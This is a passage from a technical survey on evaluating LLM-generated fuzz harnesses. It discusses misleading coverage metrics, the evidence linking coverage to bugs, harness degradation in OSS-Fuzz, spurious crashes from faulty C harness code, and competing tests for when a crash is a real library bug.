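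Setup and cleanup code is the most obvious source of coverage gained without testing for vulnerabilities. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, point out that ordinary coverage also gives an agent an incentive to call unrelated utility methods, because these raise the total. Harnesses written by people can gain coverage in a similar way. The existing OSS-Fuzz harness for jackson-databind, a Java library for reading and writing JSON, runs further fuzzing code after it calls the target method. Jackson-databind was the only target on which Loose and colleagues' generated harness failed to beat the baselines in coverage of the whole library. The extra code may be useful for testing other parts of the library, but the higher total doesn't show how well the harness tests the target method.

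Easy functions can also contribute a lot of coverage. A function that translates 80 error codes into 80 fixed messages has at least 80 branches, and a fuzzer can cover all of them with one-byte inputs. The function doesn't copy, allocate or index anything that depends on the input, so a memory error is very unlikely. A five-line function that copies an input of unknown length adds almost nothing to total coverage but deserves much more attention. This is one reason to score functions for dangerous operations before choosing targets.

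Malformed input can also raise coverage without testing much of the parser. A parser may check dozens of things before it accepts a file, and random bytes can fail each check in a different way. Each new failure reaches a new branch, so coverage rises while the fuzzer stays in these early checks. The error paths are worth testing, because cleanup after a partial failure is a likely place for memory errors, but the fuzzer may test nothing else.

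Loose and colleagues found a harness with this problem in OSS-Fuzz. It tests ANTLR4, a Java tool that generates parsers from a written grammar. The harness builds a grammar object from the fuzzer's input, then calls a method on that object to create a parser. In their experiment, coverage of this second method stayed at 0%, which Loose and colleagues attribute to grammar creation failing every time. Their own harness for the method supplied valid grammars and reached it. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the old harness, since both started without sample inputs and a timeout ended the ANTLR4 runs after 30 minutes. A stored collection of valid grammars might have helped it considerably. Still, anyone who looked only at total coverage would have seen it rise because of the grammar code, and could easily have missed that the second method never ran.

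A new harness may mostly run code that existing harnesses already cover. If it runs 5,000 lines and the project's existing harnesses run 4,900 of them, it adds only 100. Google's comparison with existing harnesses corrects for this, but counting new lines doesn't fully measure a harness's value either. Loose and colleagues' harnesses found three new bugs during 12-hour runs, two in commons-cli, which parses command-line options, and one in jsoup, which parses HTML. All three were in methods that existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses already covered, but the new harnesses supplied inputs that made those methods fail. A pipeline that keeps only harnesses that cover many new lines could discard ones like these.

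### Counting only the target function

Target-function coverage removes the contribution of setup and cleanup. Yang and colleagues count the branches that run between entry and exit for every input in the corpus and then combine the results. If $T_i$ is the set of branches that run between entry and exit on input $i$, the combined coverage is

$$T = T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_n .$$

Suppose a harness runs 500 branches, of which 460 belong to loading a file, 30 to cleanup, and 10 to the target function. Ordinary branch coverage is 500, and target-function coverage is 10. If the harness never calls the target, target-function coverage is zero.

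Loose and colleagues do the same in Java by switching the coverage recorder on after the harness has prepared its arguments and off again after the target call. They also switch it off in the code that handles expected exceptions, because an exception would skip the normal "off" command and leave the recorder counting whatever ran next.

The choice of measure changed their results. They generated harnesses with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for seven methods in six widely used Java libraries. Median coverage was 26% higher than with the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses when measured only during the target call, but 6% higher when measured across the whole package. (The text describes these figures as line coverage, while the graph's caption describes them as branch coverage.) The smaller figure may understate how much better the new harnesses test the target, because most of the package is irrelevant to it.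 But the larger figure favors the new harnesses, because the system used target coverage as feedback to improve them and the people who wrote the old ones presumably did not.

Yang and colleagues reported a smaller improvement. In their one-hour runs, 69.2% of the best earlier method's harnesses increased coverage of their target. HarnessAgent's share was about 6 percentage points higher, although they claim a gap of more than 10 in their abstract. HarnessAgent also had fewer functions with only 1 to 25 covered branches and slightly more with 100 or more.

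Target-function coverage still measures only whether code ran. The capped harness for `read_tag` scores 100%, because the cap restricts the values the function receives but not the paths it takes. The measure also normally includes the code that the target calls, so logging code counts toward the score of a target that writes long log messages. Nor does a high score mean the target was a good choice, since a harness can fully cover the function that translates error codes, where there is almost nothing to find.

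### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Despite these problems, the basic argument for coverage is strong. Code that never runs can't reveal a bug, so zero coverage of the target function is conclusive evidence that the harness doesn't test its target. Low coverage is also useful to measure, because a developer can use it to decide where to look. High coverage is much weaker evidence of good testing, and researchers have disagreed for years about how much weaker.

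One of the best-known sceptical results comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), who studied ordinary test suites written by developers. They injected artificial bugs into programs and compared how much code each suite covered with how many of the bugs it caught. The correlation was moderate to strong, but larger suites tend to both cover more code and catch more bugs, and only a weak correlation remained after controlling for suite size. Chen and colleagues later criticised how the study had grouped suites by size and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments, according to *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022).

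That dispute affects later advice about fuzzing. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found that 14 used code coverage to judge performance. They recommended counting known bugs first and treating coverage as a secondary measure. They argued that maximising coverage has no fundamental link to finding bugs, and that if the correlation is weak, a large increase in coverage might bring only a negligible increase in bugs found. They didn't measure the correlation themselves, and Böhme and colleagues trace the claim that it may be weak to the contested 2014 study.

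Measurements on fuzzers themselves have since given mixed results. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for evaluating fuzzers, found correlations mostly below 0.60 between the number of unique bugs and line coverage. Böhme and colleagues found a much stronger relationship when they ran 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs from OSS-Fuzz. Each combination had 20 runs of 23 hours, for a total of about 13 years of processor time. Software grouped the resulting 341,595 bug reports into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers then reduced to 235.

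Böhme and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ items without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t} d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between item $t$'s positions in the two rankings. As a campaign went on, branch coverage and the number of bugs rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91. The value for individual programs ranged from 0.61 to above 0.99.

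Böhme and colleagues then ranked the fuzzers by branch coverage and by bugs found. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5, so the fuzzer with the most coverage was often not the one that found the most bugs. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The first comes from tracking each fuzzer over time. Total coverage and total bugs found can only go up during a campaign, so some of the 0.91 correlation is due to the way it is measured. The second comes from comparing fuzzers at the end of their runs, which is closer to the decision a developer has to make.

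The timing of bug discoveries also supports the distinction between reaching code and triggering a bug. A fuzzer ran most of the branches it would cover in 23 hours within the first 15 minutes, but it kept finding new bugs after that. Böhme and colleagues cite a study by Wei and colleagues in which more than half the bugs turned up in the last two-thirds of a campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Many of those late bugs must have been in code the fuzzer had already run without triggering them.

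### Noisy bug counts

The newest study supports coverage more strongly. Madadi and colleagues, including Böhme, suspected that the agreement was only moderate partly because bug counts are unreliable. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's rank can depend heavily on which programs are in the test.

To measure this, they randomly split a set of benchmark programs in half, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and compared the rankings. They repeated the split up to 10,000 times. They used two datasets, one from Böhme and colleagues' experiment on FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and one from new runs on Magma. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

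| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | Branch coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Branch coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on one set of programs predicted their ranking by bugs found on another set better than their bug counts on the first set did. On Magma, which has many known bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. These results complicate Klees and colleagues' advice to put bugs first. A bug count is closer to the real aim, but a small sample of bugs may be too noisy to show which fuzzer is better.

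Coverage figures also contain errors, though these are often smaller. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, notes that some tools record coverage in a fixed-size table where two pieces of code can share an entry, which can understate coverage by up to 9%.

None of these results transfers directly to harness generation. Madadi and colleagues and Böhme and colleagues compared fuzzers that all used the same harness for a given program, and the OSS-Fuzz harnesses in FuzzBench came from project maintainers or security researchers. The fuzzers could not impose a 32-byte cap or call an unrelated utility function, so one that covered more code had found better inputs. When a system compares several model-written harnesses, the harness itself changes, and coverage can rise for all the reasons above. Using coverage as a reward further encourages harnesses that raise it in these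 ways. An experiment that ran many different harnesses for the same functions and counted the known bugs each one found would give more direct evidence.

### What happens when the harness changes

*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) provides the closest available evidence. It followed 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz between 2016 and 2024, through 9,609 versions of their harnesses, most of them written by people. It compared the week before and the week after each of 6,411 updates.

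The estimated percentage change in line coverage was only 0.006, and it was no longer statistically significant when Görz and colleagues included outliers. But bug-finding improved by an estimated 0.01 bugs per changed line of project code, with a p-value of about $10^{-17}$. Someone who judged those updates by line coverage alone would have concluded that they achieved almost nothing.

This was not a controlled experiment. Developers may update a harness when they add a new feature, and new features bring new bugs. Dividing by the number of changed lines only partly corrects for this. A modified harness can also produce new spurious crashes, some of which may have been counted as bugs. But the result is consistent with the four-step model, in which a harness can expose more bugs in the same code by putting that code into more states.

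Over longer periods, the study also found that projects with higher line coverage tended to have higher bug-finding rates, at least up to about 50% coverage. Above that, the results varied, probably because few projects had such high coverage. Average coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated the harnesses, though about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points within six months of their last update.

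A fuzzing setup can fail without anyone noticing. At the end of 2022, part of the build for curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped working because its copy of OpenSSL no longer compiled. Some harnesses still built and ran, so the system reported no general failure. Fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year, until the developers fixed the problem in early 2024. A drop in coverage was one of the few visible signs of the failure.

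In other projects, the coverage figure itself was misleading. Coverage is a percentage of all the lines in the report, and 47 of the 322 cases that Görz and colleagues examined by hand involved reports that included outside code. The most extreme was grpc-httpjson-transcoding, a project of 255 lines. In late 2021, its report began to include two external libraries totaling 42,000 lines, and its coverage fell by 93%, although its own code may have been tested as well as before. A good harness update can also lower the percentage if it connects the harness to code that the compiler had previously removed as unused.

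Faulty measurement can have a similar effect. For one harness in sudo, which lets users run commands with another user's privileges, the reported corpus shrank from about 12,000 inputs to 21 in early 2023. Görz and colleagues traced such drops to coverage runs that exhausted their memory or time. OSS-Fuzz had ignored these errors and reported the incomplete runs as successful. Its developers have since worked with the researchers to correct this.

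Görz and colleagues also describe a hypothetical project whose sample inputs already cover 80% of its code. Every valid input ends with a checksum. When the fuzzer changes a byte, the checksum almost always stops matching, so the program rejects the new input early. Reported coverage stays at 80% every day because of the original samples, while the fuzzer tests practically nothing new. To help developers notice this, Görz and colleagues added the corpus size to Fuzz Introspector, the tool that reports on fuzzing in OSS-Fuzz. If the corpus stays tiny while coverage is high, this suggests that the fuzzer is not producing useful inputs of its own.

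## Crashes caused by the harness's own errors

A harness can also fail in the opposite way, by crashing when the library has no bug. People then have to spend time working out what caused each spurious crash. Amusuo and colleagues add that maintainers who receive false reports lose trust in the system and the team behind it. Spurious crashes also waste machine time. libFuzzer normally stops at the first crash, so a harness that crashes on most inputs never gets far into its target.

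Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) sorted the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by direct cause in *Understanding Large Language Model Based Fuzz Driver Generation*, an earlier version of *How Effective Are They?* Of the 9,107 failed harnesses they examined, 2,734 failed at run time. Their run-time categories are wrong size checks, badly initialised arguments, missing steps or checks around a call, faulty cleanup, and mistakes with standard C functions. Repairing such a harness would mean fixing its own logic, call order, memory handling or arguments.

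### Faults in the harness's own logic

Some faults have nothing to do with the library's rules. The simplest is a missing size check:

```c
uint32_t count;
memcpy(&count, data, sizeof count);   /* reads four bytes even if size is 1 */
```

A fuzzer tries very short inputs early, so AddressSanitizer will soon stop this harness. The fault is easy to recognise because the stack trace (the list of functions running when the error occurred) points to the harness itself. Zhang and colleagues mention another obvious mistake, passing a read-only string to `mkstemp`, a standard function that writes a new temporary file's name into the string it receives.

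A harness can also leak its own memory. This one copies the input so that it can add the zero byte that cJSON's parser needs:

```c
char *copy = malloc(size + 1);
memcpy(copy, data, size);
copy[size] = '\0';
cJSON *json = cJSON_Parse(copy);
if (json == NULL) return 0;           /* never frees copy */
```

Most random inputs aren't valid JSON, so the harness leaks a copy of nearly every input it tries.

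Stale state is harder to diagnose. In this hypothetical harness, a variable keeps its value from one input to the next:

```c
static Session *s = NULL;

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    if (s == NULL) s = session_new();
    session_feed(s, data, size);
    if (size > 0 && data[0] == 'Q')
        session_free(s);              /* s still holds the old address */
    return 0;
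}
```

An input that starts with "Q" makes the harness free the session but keep its address. On the next input, the harness passes that address to `session_feed`, and AddressSanitizer reports a use of freed memory inside the library. libFuzzer then saves the second input, although the first caused the problem. A developer who replays the saved file in a fresh process will see no crash.

### Wrong call order and missing setup

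Lyu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation*, show a correct harness for libvpx, a video library. It initialises a decoder, returns if that fails, passes the fuzzer's bytes to the decoder, fetches the decoded frames one at a time, and destroys the decoder at the end. Leaving out the initialisation could produce this:

```c
vpx_codec_ctx_t decoder;              /* nothing initialises it */
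vpx_codec_decode(&decoder, data, size, NULL, 0);
```

The decoder structure now contains whatever bytes were already on the stack. If libvpx treats some of them as an address, the program may crash inside `vpx_codec_decode`. Different compiler settings may leave different bytes on the stack, and the crash may disappear.

A function's declaration often doesn't show what setup the function needs. One of Zhang and colleagues' test functions reads a file into igraph, a library for analysing networks. By default, igraph aborts the whole program when it meets malformed input. A fuzzer supplies mostly malformed input, so the harness first has to replace igraph's error handler. Some of the project's unit tests contain the call that does this. Another function, `pj_stun_msg_decode`, needs a memory pool, and the harness must initialise a pool cache before it can create one. When the researchers asked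 the models for a complete harness in one go, none of the harnesses got every detail of this chain of calls right.

Failing to check for a null pointer between two calls has a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues built PromptFuzz, a generator that changes the combination of library functions in its prompts according to coverage. In its first 24 hours of fuzzing, 14 crashes were not valid bugs, and 8 of these came from null pointers. Lyu and colleagues blame the library for these 8 because it didn't check the pointer, though a maintainer might disagree.

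### Wrong ownership or cleanup

In C, a programmer has to know which part of a program is responsible for freeing each piece of memory. A harness for cJSON could easily get this wrong:

```c
cJSON *root = cJSON_CreateObject();
cJSON *item = cJSON_Parse(text);
cJSON_AddItemToObject(root, "value", item);   /* root now owns item */
cJSON_Delete(item);
cJSON_Delete(root);                           /* visits item again */
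```

Once the harness adds the item to the object, deleting the object also deletes the item. The harness deletes the item separately as well, so its last line reads freed memory. The error occurs inside `cJSON_Delete`, and someone who doesn't know the ownership rule could reasonably suspect a bug there.

Callbacks, which are functions a harness supplies for the library to call, raise the same problem. Amusuo and colleagues traced one crash to a callback that freed a pointer it had received, which led to a second attempt to free the same memory. The rules their system had derived for the target function didn't cover what a callback may do.

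Forgotten cleanup is common too. PromptFuzz fuzzes each generated program for a while before accepting it. Lyu and colleagues report that it discarded 10,260 programs for triggering an error at this stage. Invalid memory accesses that ended in a segmentation fault accounted for 33% and memory leaks for 29%. Lyu and colleagues also wrote their own detector, which found 324 programs that left files open.

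### Invalid arguments

A harness can make the right calls in the right order and still pass bad values. Suppose that it has set up the libvpx decoder properly but takes the length of the video data from the input itself:

```c
if (size < 4) return 0;
uint32_t len;
memcpy(&len, data, 4);
vpx_codec_decode(&decoder, data + 4, len, NULL, 0);
```

The buffer after the first four bytes holds `size - 4` bytes, regardless of the value of `len`. If an eight-byte input encodes a length of 1,000, the decoder receives four bytes and may try to read 996 more. AddressSanitizer would then report an overflow in libvpx, although the library could not have detected that the length was wrong.

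Other invalid arguments cause crashes only occasionally. Lyu and colleagues found a misuse of the compression library zlib that crashed only on special values, and another in libpng, where one function needs a set of mutually consistent arguments. Both had passed PromptFuzz's trial runs.

The available counts differ on which faults are most common. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a function's header and declaration, badly initialised arguments and missing steps or checks made up about 43% of all failures. Problems with size checks and cleanup together made up only about 2%, and most of the rest were compile errors. By contrast, 29% of the programs that PromptFuzz discarded leaked memory. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked for a harness for one function, while PromptFuzz by default asked for a program that used five, which leaves more objects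 to clean up. The PromptFuzz figure also counts a symptom, memory leaks, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted causes such as badly initialised arguments.

### LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane`

In the LibRaw example that Amusuo and colleagues use, the harness passes an invalid argument because it skips the setup that would have produced a valid one. The target function, shortened and with some names changed, works like this:

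```c
int crxDecodePlane(void *p, uint32_t plane)
{
    CrxImage *img = (CrxImage *)p;
    for (int r = 0; r < img->tileRows; r++)
        for (int c = 0; c < img->tileCols; c++) {
            CrxTile *t = img->tiles + r * img->tileCols + c;
            CrxPlaneComp *comp = t->comps + plane;
            uint64_t start = t->dataOffset + comp->dataOffset;
            /* ... */
        }
    return 0;
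}
```

The first line of the body is a cast. It makes the compiler treat the memory at `p` as a `CrxImage`, but it doesn't check or convert anything. The harness passes the address of its random buffer as `p`, along with a plane number from 0 to 3. There are then three likely outcomes:

1. If the buffer is too short to hold the fields that the function needs, the function reads past the end of it. AddressSanitizer reports a heap buffer overflow.
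2. If the buffer is long enough but the bytes in the position of `tileRows` or `tileCols` are all zero, the function returns without decoding anything.
3. Otherwise, the function takes the bytes in the position of `tiles` and uses them as an address. Random bytes almost never form the address of memory that the program owns, so the attempt to read `t->comps` causes a segmentation fault.

Almost every run therefore either crashes or does no useful work. Making the buffer at least as large as a `CrxImage` would prevent the overflow but not the segmentation fault. Even with a genuine image, the plane number has to be smaller than the number of planes in the image. If the image has one plane and the harness passes 3 as the plane number, the function reads beyond the array of plane records. Normally `crxLoadRaw` initialises the structure, and `crxSetupImageData` has to run before the decoder does.

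With the intermediate functions left out, AddressSanitizer's report on a short buffer would look roughly like this:

```text
heap-buffer-overflow (read)
    #0  LibRaw::crxDecodePlane
    #1  LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput
memory allocated in
    #0  operator new
    #1  LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput
```

A real vulnerability could produce the same first two lines. If an attacker could craft a photo that made LibRaw build an undersized structure, the same function would read past the end of it, and AddressSanitizer would report the same type of error. AddressSanitizer doesn't record that the buffer was supposed to contain a `CrxImage` or which code was responsible for building one.

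The second half of the report is more helpful, because it shows that the harness allocated the buffer. But the report for the segmentation fault in the third outcome lacks this information, because the bad address doesn't belong to any buffer and AddressSanitizer has no allocation to report. `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput` appears in the trace of every crash found with a harness, including those caused by real bugs, so it doesn't show whether the harness is at fault. Someone has to read the code that calls `crxDecodePlane` to find out whether any real caller can pass such a structure.

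### How often the harness is at fault

Several studies have counted spurious crashes from model-written harnesses. In *CKGFuzzer*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fuzzed eight C libraries and had a language model decide whether each crash came from API misuse or from the library. The table lists their result with the other studies' counts. The last row counts failed harnesses and is included because readers may otherwise mistake that figure for a crash rate.

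| Study | Spurious or failed | Out of | Share | What they counted | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusuo and colleagues (OSS-Fuzz-Gen without added constraints) | 3,583 | 5,080 | 70.5% | Crashes from ten trials for each of 1,555 functions | The system's own labels |
| Xu and colleagues (CKGFuzzer) | 168 | 199 | 84.4% | Unique crashes attributed to API misuse | A language model; people checked a 10% sample |
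| Lyu and colleagues (PromptFuzz, 24 hours) | 14 | 44 | 31.8% | Unique crashes that were not valid bugs | The researchers, by hand |
| Lyu and colleagues (PromptFuzz, with 15 more days) | 16 | 49 | 32.7% | The same | The researchers, by hand |
| Zhang and colleagues (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 2,734 | 9,107 | 30.0% | Failed harnesses with run-time errors | Software, with debugging by hand |

These percentages aren't a fair way to rank the systems, because PromptFuzz's 32% was measured after heavy filtering. The choice of libraries can't be the whole reason PromptFuzz looks much better than CKGFuzzer, because all eight of CKGFuzzer's libraries are also among PromptFuzz's 14. Before the count, PromptFuzz had thrown away the 10,260 programs that triggered an error in trial runs. Lyu and colleagues examined 140 of those by hand, and all but one contained API misuse. If the discarded programs had been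 counted, the share of spurious results would have been close to 100%. The 32% is useful to someone who wants to run PromptFuzz, but it is a poor measure of how well the model writes harnesses.

The two studies also treat bad pointers in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues count a crash as misuse if the harness passed an invalid pointer that the library failed to check, and they also count other doubtful cases as misuse. Lyu and colleagues attribute the null-pointer crashes to a weakness in the library, and therefore claim an accuracy of 86% (38 of 44), with only 14% of their crashes spurious.

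The models that classify crashes also make mistakes. CKGFuzzer's model classified 31 of the 199 crashes as library bugs, but Xu and colleagues confirmed only 11 of them on review. If the other 20 were all spurious, the total number of spurious crashes would rise to 188 of 199, or about 94%. The researchers also checked 10% of the crashes that the model classified as misuse, and agreed with every classification. That sample contained only about 17 crashes, though. If one in ten of the model's misuse classifications were wrong, a random sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in six.

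The OSS-Fuzz-Gen figure is fairly stable across the three groups of functions, at 69% to 73%. However, subtracting the 3,583 false positives from the total leaves 1,497 crashes, while Amusuo and colleagues also report that the crash analyzer, the agent that decides whether the program or the harness is at fault, attributed 2,785 to the program. The corresponding run with added constraints leaves 1,445, which doesn't match either. The two counts presumably come from different stages of classification, so 70% is best treated as approximate. The crashes also come from repeated attempts at the same functions, so one misunderstanding of a function could cause several.

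A generator can be useful even if a high share of its crashes are spurious. Yang and colleagues found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 projects with HarnessAgent. A security team might accept many false alarms to find vulnerabilities like these, as long as the false alarms take little effort to dismiss.

### Why bottom-up fuzzing raises the rate

cJSON's parser must handle any properly terminated string, but an inner function may accept far fewer inputs. `crxDecodePlane`, for example, requires a valid image structure with working pointers, which only a tiny share of possible 2,048-byte buffers contain.

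Inner functions can also have several rules, and breaking any one of them may cause a crash. Amusuo and colleagues had an agent derive the rules for functions in their benchmark, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the harnesses followed them. When OSS-Fuzz-Gen didn't receive the rules in advance, its harnesses satisfied 73% of them, but only 39% of the harnesses satisfied every rule that applied, with about four rules per harness on average. The exact values are uncertain because models produced both the rules and the verdicts, and people checked only a small sample. Still, the results illustrate how a generator can follow most of the rules and yet break at least one in most of its harnesses.

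The scarcity of real bugs makes the problem worse. Suppose that 2% of harnesses would expose a real bug, that 10% contain a fault that causes a spurious crash, and that no harness does both. If each of these harnesses produces one crash, precision is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.10}\approx 17\%,$$

and about 83% of the crashes are spurious. Halving the number of faulty harnesses reduces that share only to 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a high spurious-crash rate doesn't require most harnesses to be bad. In software that people have already fuzzed for years, even fairly rare mistakes in the harness can outnumber the remaining bugs.

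The table can't show how large the effect of bottom-up fuzzing is. OSS-Fuzz-Gen targets inner functions with low coverage, while PromptFuzz and CKGFuzzer take their functions from the libraries' public interfaces, yet CKGFuzzer has the highest rate. Many public functions also take an object that another function must create first, so calling one directly with random bytes can cause a false crash, just as calling an inner function can.

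### Spurious crashes without a language model

Older harness generators had this problem too. Hopper, a 2023 library fuzzer that doesn't use a language model, assembles sequences of library calls and learns which ones are valid by running them. According to Lyu and colleagues, it inserts an assertion after each call that returns a pointer, to avoid crashes from invalid null pointers. The same fault caused 8 of PromptFuzz's 14 invalid crashes. AFGen, which builds harnesses for the internal functions of applications, has to reconstruct the arguments that real callers would pass, much as OSS-Fuzz-Gen does.

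The 94% figure for spurious crashes comes from NEXZZER, a fuzzer that is not based on a language model, though people often repeat it as if it described model-written harnesses. The figure's similarity to the 188 of 199 calculated for CKGFuzzer is a coincidence.

Language models may still have made the problem more common. Amusuo and colleagues argue that generators based on program analysis take a lot of work to build but tend to cause fewer spurious crashes, because they follow the way existing code uses the library. A model can combine functions in ways that no existing program does. Such a combination may reach code that older generators would miss, but there may be no working example to show whether it is allowed.

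## When a crash counts as a bug in the library

People can agree on every detail of a crash and still disagree about whether the library has a bug, as with PromptFuzz's null-pointer crashes. Researchers have used at least three tests to decide, and the tests produce different results in some common situations.

### The contract test

Under the contract test, a crash is a bug in the library if the calls followed the library's documented rules, and API misuse if they broke them. In *Automatic Library Fuzzing through API Relation Evolvement* (2025), Lin, Zhang and colleagues applied a version of this test by hand to the crashes that their library fuzzer, NEXZZER, found. They relied first on official documentation and code comments. If these clearly stated a rule that the calls broke, the researchers labelled the crash as misuse, even if the rule was debatable, such as one that leaves null checks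 to the caller.

Where the documentation didn't cover the question, they looked at how existing programs called the function and at past discussions among developers. They were unsure whether one crash in the colour-management library LCMS was a bug until they found that the developer had already dealt with a similar problem in another function with similar code.

They spent about 90 hours on all this. NEXZZER alone produced 7,291 crashes, so they averaged under 45 seconds per crash. Most crashes followed recurring patterns, which helps explain the speed, but they can't have checked many of them closely against the documentation.

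### The entry-point test

Amusuo and colleagues call a crash feasible if it can be triggered from the project's external entry points. Leaving out tests, they identify these as the root-level functions in the project's call graph, meaning functions that nothing else in the project calls. To decide whether a crash is feasible, someone works out which conditions caused it and then checks whether the real callers could produce them.

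Taken literally, this definition makes the verdict on a crash in a library's public function depend on whether the project itself calls that function, even though outside programs can call it either way. If nothing in the project calls it, the function is a root-level entry point, so almost any crash from calling it directly is feasible. If the project calls it even once, it is no longer root-level, and the verdict depends on how the project's code uses it.

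### The public-harness test

Sheng and colleagues use a condition called Security Boundary Respect, one of their four principles for a correct harness. A harness $H$ satisfies it if

$$\forall \vec b, A:\ \mathrm{crash}_O(H(\vec b),A)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists H'\in\mathcal H_{\mathrm{PUB}},\ \vec b':\ \mathrm{crash}_O(H'(\vec b'),A).$$

Here $\vec b$ is a sequence of fuzzer inputs, $A$ is a function and line in the library, and $O$ is the sanitizer that detects the error. $\mathcal H_{\mathrm{PUB}}$ is the set of harnesses that call only public functions and follow their usage rules. In words, whenever $H$ crashes in the library, some harness in $\mathcal H_{\mathrm{PUB}}$ must be able to crash at the same place, though perhaps on different inputs. If no such harness exists, the crash depends on bypassing the library's defences, and Sheng and colleagues place it outside the threat model (the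 assumptions about what an attacker can do).

Because the second harness has to follow the library's rules, this test includes the contract test. It compares only the location of the crash, not the cause, so two unrelated errors on the same line would match. Nobody can try every possible harness, so failing to find one that reproduces the crash doesn't prove that none exists. In practice, the system checks whether the call graph contains a path from any public function to the target code. Such a path is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a public harness can reproduce the crash.

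If there is no such path, the system falls back on an internal function that keeps as much of the normal validation as possible. Under the formula, a crash in the target code from a harness that calls this function could count only if the call graph had missed a path, so the system is more permissive than its own definition. Sheng and colleagues also exempt harnesses that a project's own developers wrote, because developers can knowingly call internal functions and take responsibility for the result. This makes the condition partly a rule about what outsiders should report.

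### Four hard cases

The table applies each test to four kinds of crash.

| Crash | Contract test | Entry-point test | Public-harness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flexbuffers::GetRoot` receives one byte | Bug, unless callers must verify the buffer first | Not a bug | Bug, unless callers must verify the buffer first |
| A public function fails on input that the project itself never passes | Bug if the documentation allows the input | Not a bug if only the project's own use counts | Bug if the documentation allows the input |
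| A public function has an undocumented precondition | Unclear | Not a bug if the project's callers always meet it | Unclear |
| An internal function fails, but all its current callers use it safely | Often unclear, since internal rules may be unwritten | Not a bug in this version | Not a bug in this version |

`GetRoot` is a function in FlatBuffers, a library for storing structured data as bytes. It reads the last two bytes of a buffer to find out how the data is stored, but it doesn't check that the buffer has two bytes. In an example from Amusuo and colleagues, a harness passed it a single byte, and the function read outside the buffer. A language-model agent then examined flatc, the project's command-line tool, and found that it calls `VerifyBuffer` before calling `GetRoot` on a FlexBuffer file. `VerifyBuffer` ensures that the buffer has at least three bytes, so the agent judged the crash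 infeasible.

Amusuo and colleagues agree with that verdict but also attribute the crash to "a bug in the target function". Both descriptions can be correct, because the function lacks a check and flatc doesn't need it. But flatc's precaution doesn't protect other programs, and one of them might call `GetRoot` on data from the network without verifying it. An attacker could then send the single byte. Whether the fault lies with that program or with FlatBuffers depends on what the documentation requires of callers.

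The same study includes a crash that three public functions could trigger. The agent called the crash feasible for that reason in one run, but infeasible in another because the project itself used all three functions correctly. Both answers could have been right about the code, since they differed only on whether other programs' use of the library counts. Repeated runs often disagreed, for various reasons.

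An OpenSSL bug illustrates why use by other programs should count. OpenSSL's unit tests call `BN_set_bit`, which sets one bit of a large number, and `BN_mod_exp_mont_consttime`, which performs modular exponentiation, but never in the same test. NEXZZER called both in one sequence and found an integer overflow. Lin and colleagues report that the developers confirmed and fixed the bug. Someone who accepted only existing patterns of use could have dismissed the crash.

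Undocumented preconditions are difficult because callers can be expected to know some of them but not others. Every C programmer knows that a pointer must refer to valid memory, so no manual needs to explain it. But Xu and colleagues describe a function in LCMS that copies a string from the caller into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. If the documentation doesn't give a maximum length, a caller can't be expected to respect one, and it seems fair to blame the library. People can also assume rules that are too strict. Sheng and colleagues reported a harness for elfutils, a set of tools for program files, because it lacked null checks before cleanup, but they withdrew the report when a maintainer pointed out that the cleanup functions already accept null.

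Whether a crash in an internal function counts as a library bug can change even if the function stays the same. Suppose every current caller of LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane` supplies a valid plane number. If a harness supplies a number above the limit, the resulting crash fails both the entry-point test and the public-harness test. If a developer later adds a caller that takes the plane number directly from a photo, an attacker can cause the same crash through a public function, and the crash then passes both tests.

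Another weakness of the contract test is that it can classify a vulnerability in the project's own code as misuse. If a comment in the code states the limit, the new caller has broken a rule, so the crash is technically misuse. The LibRaw developers still need to fix the vulnerability, which they could do in the caller, and the contract test helps to locate the mistake.

### Should missing checks count?

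The best argument for discarding these crashes is that an attacker usually controls a file or a network message, not the arguments of an internal function. If every route to the function rejects the bad value, no attacker can exploit the missing check. Lin and colleagues note that library developers typically don't act on misuse crashes because they have no real security implications. Adding checks everywhere can also slow a library down, so a library may deliberately do all its validation in one function to keep later functions fast. Some checks are impossible in C, which has no general way to test whether an arbitrary address points to valid memory.

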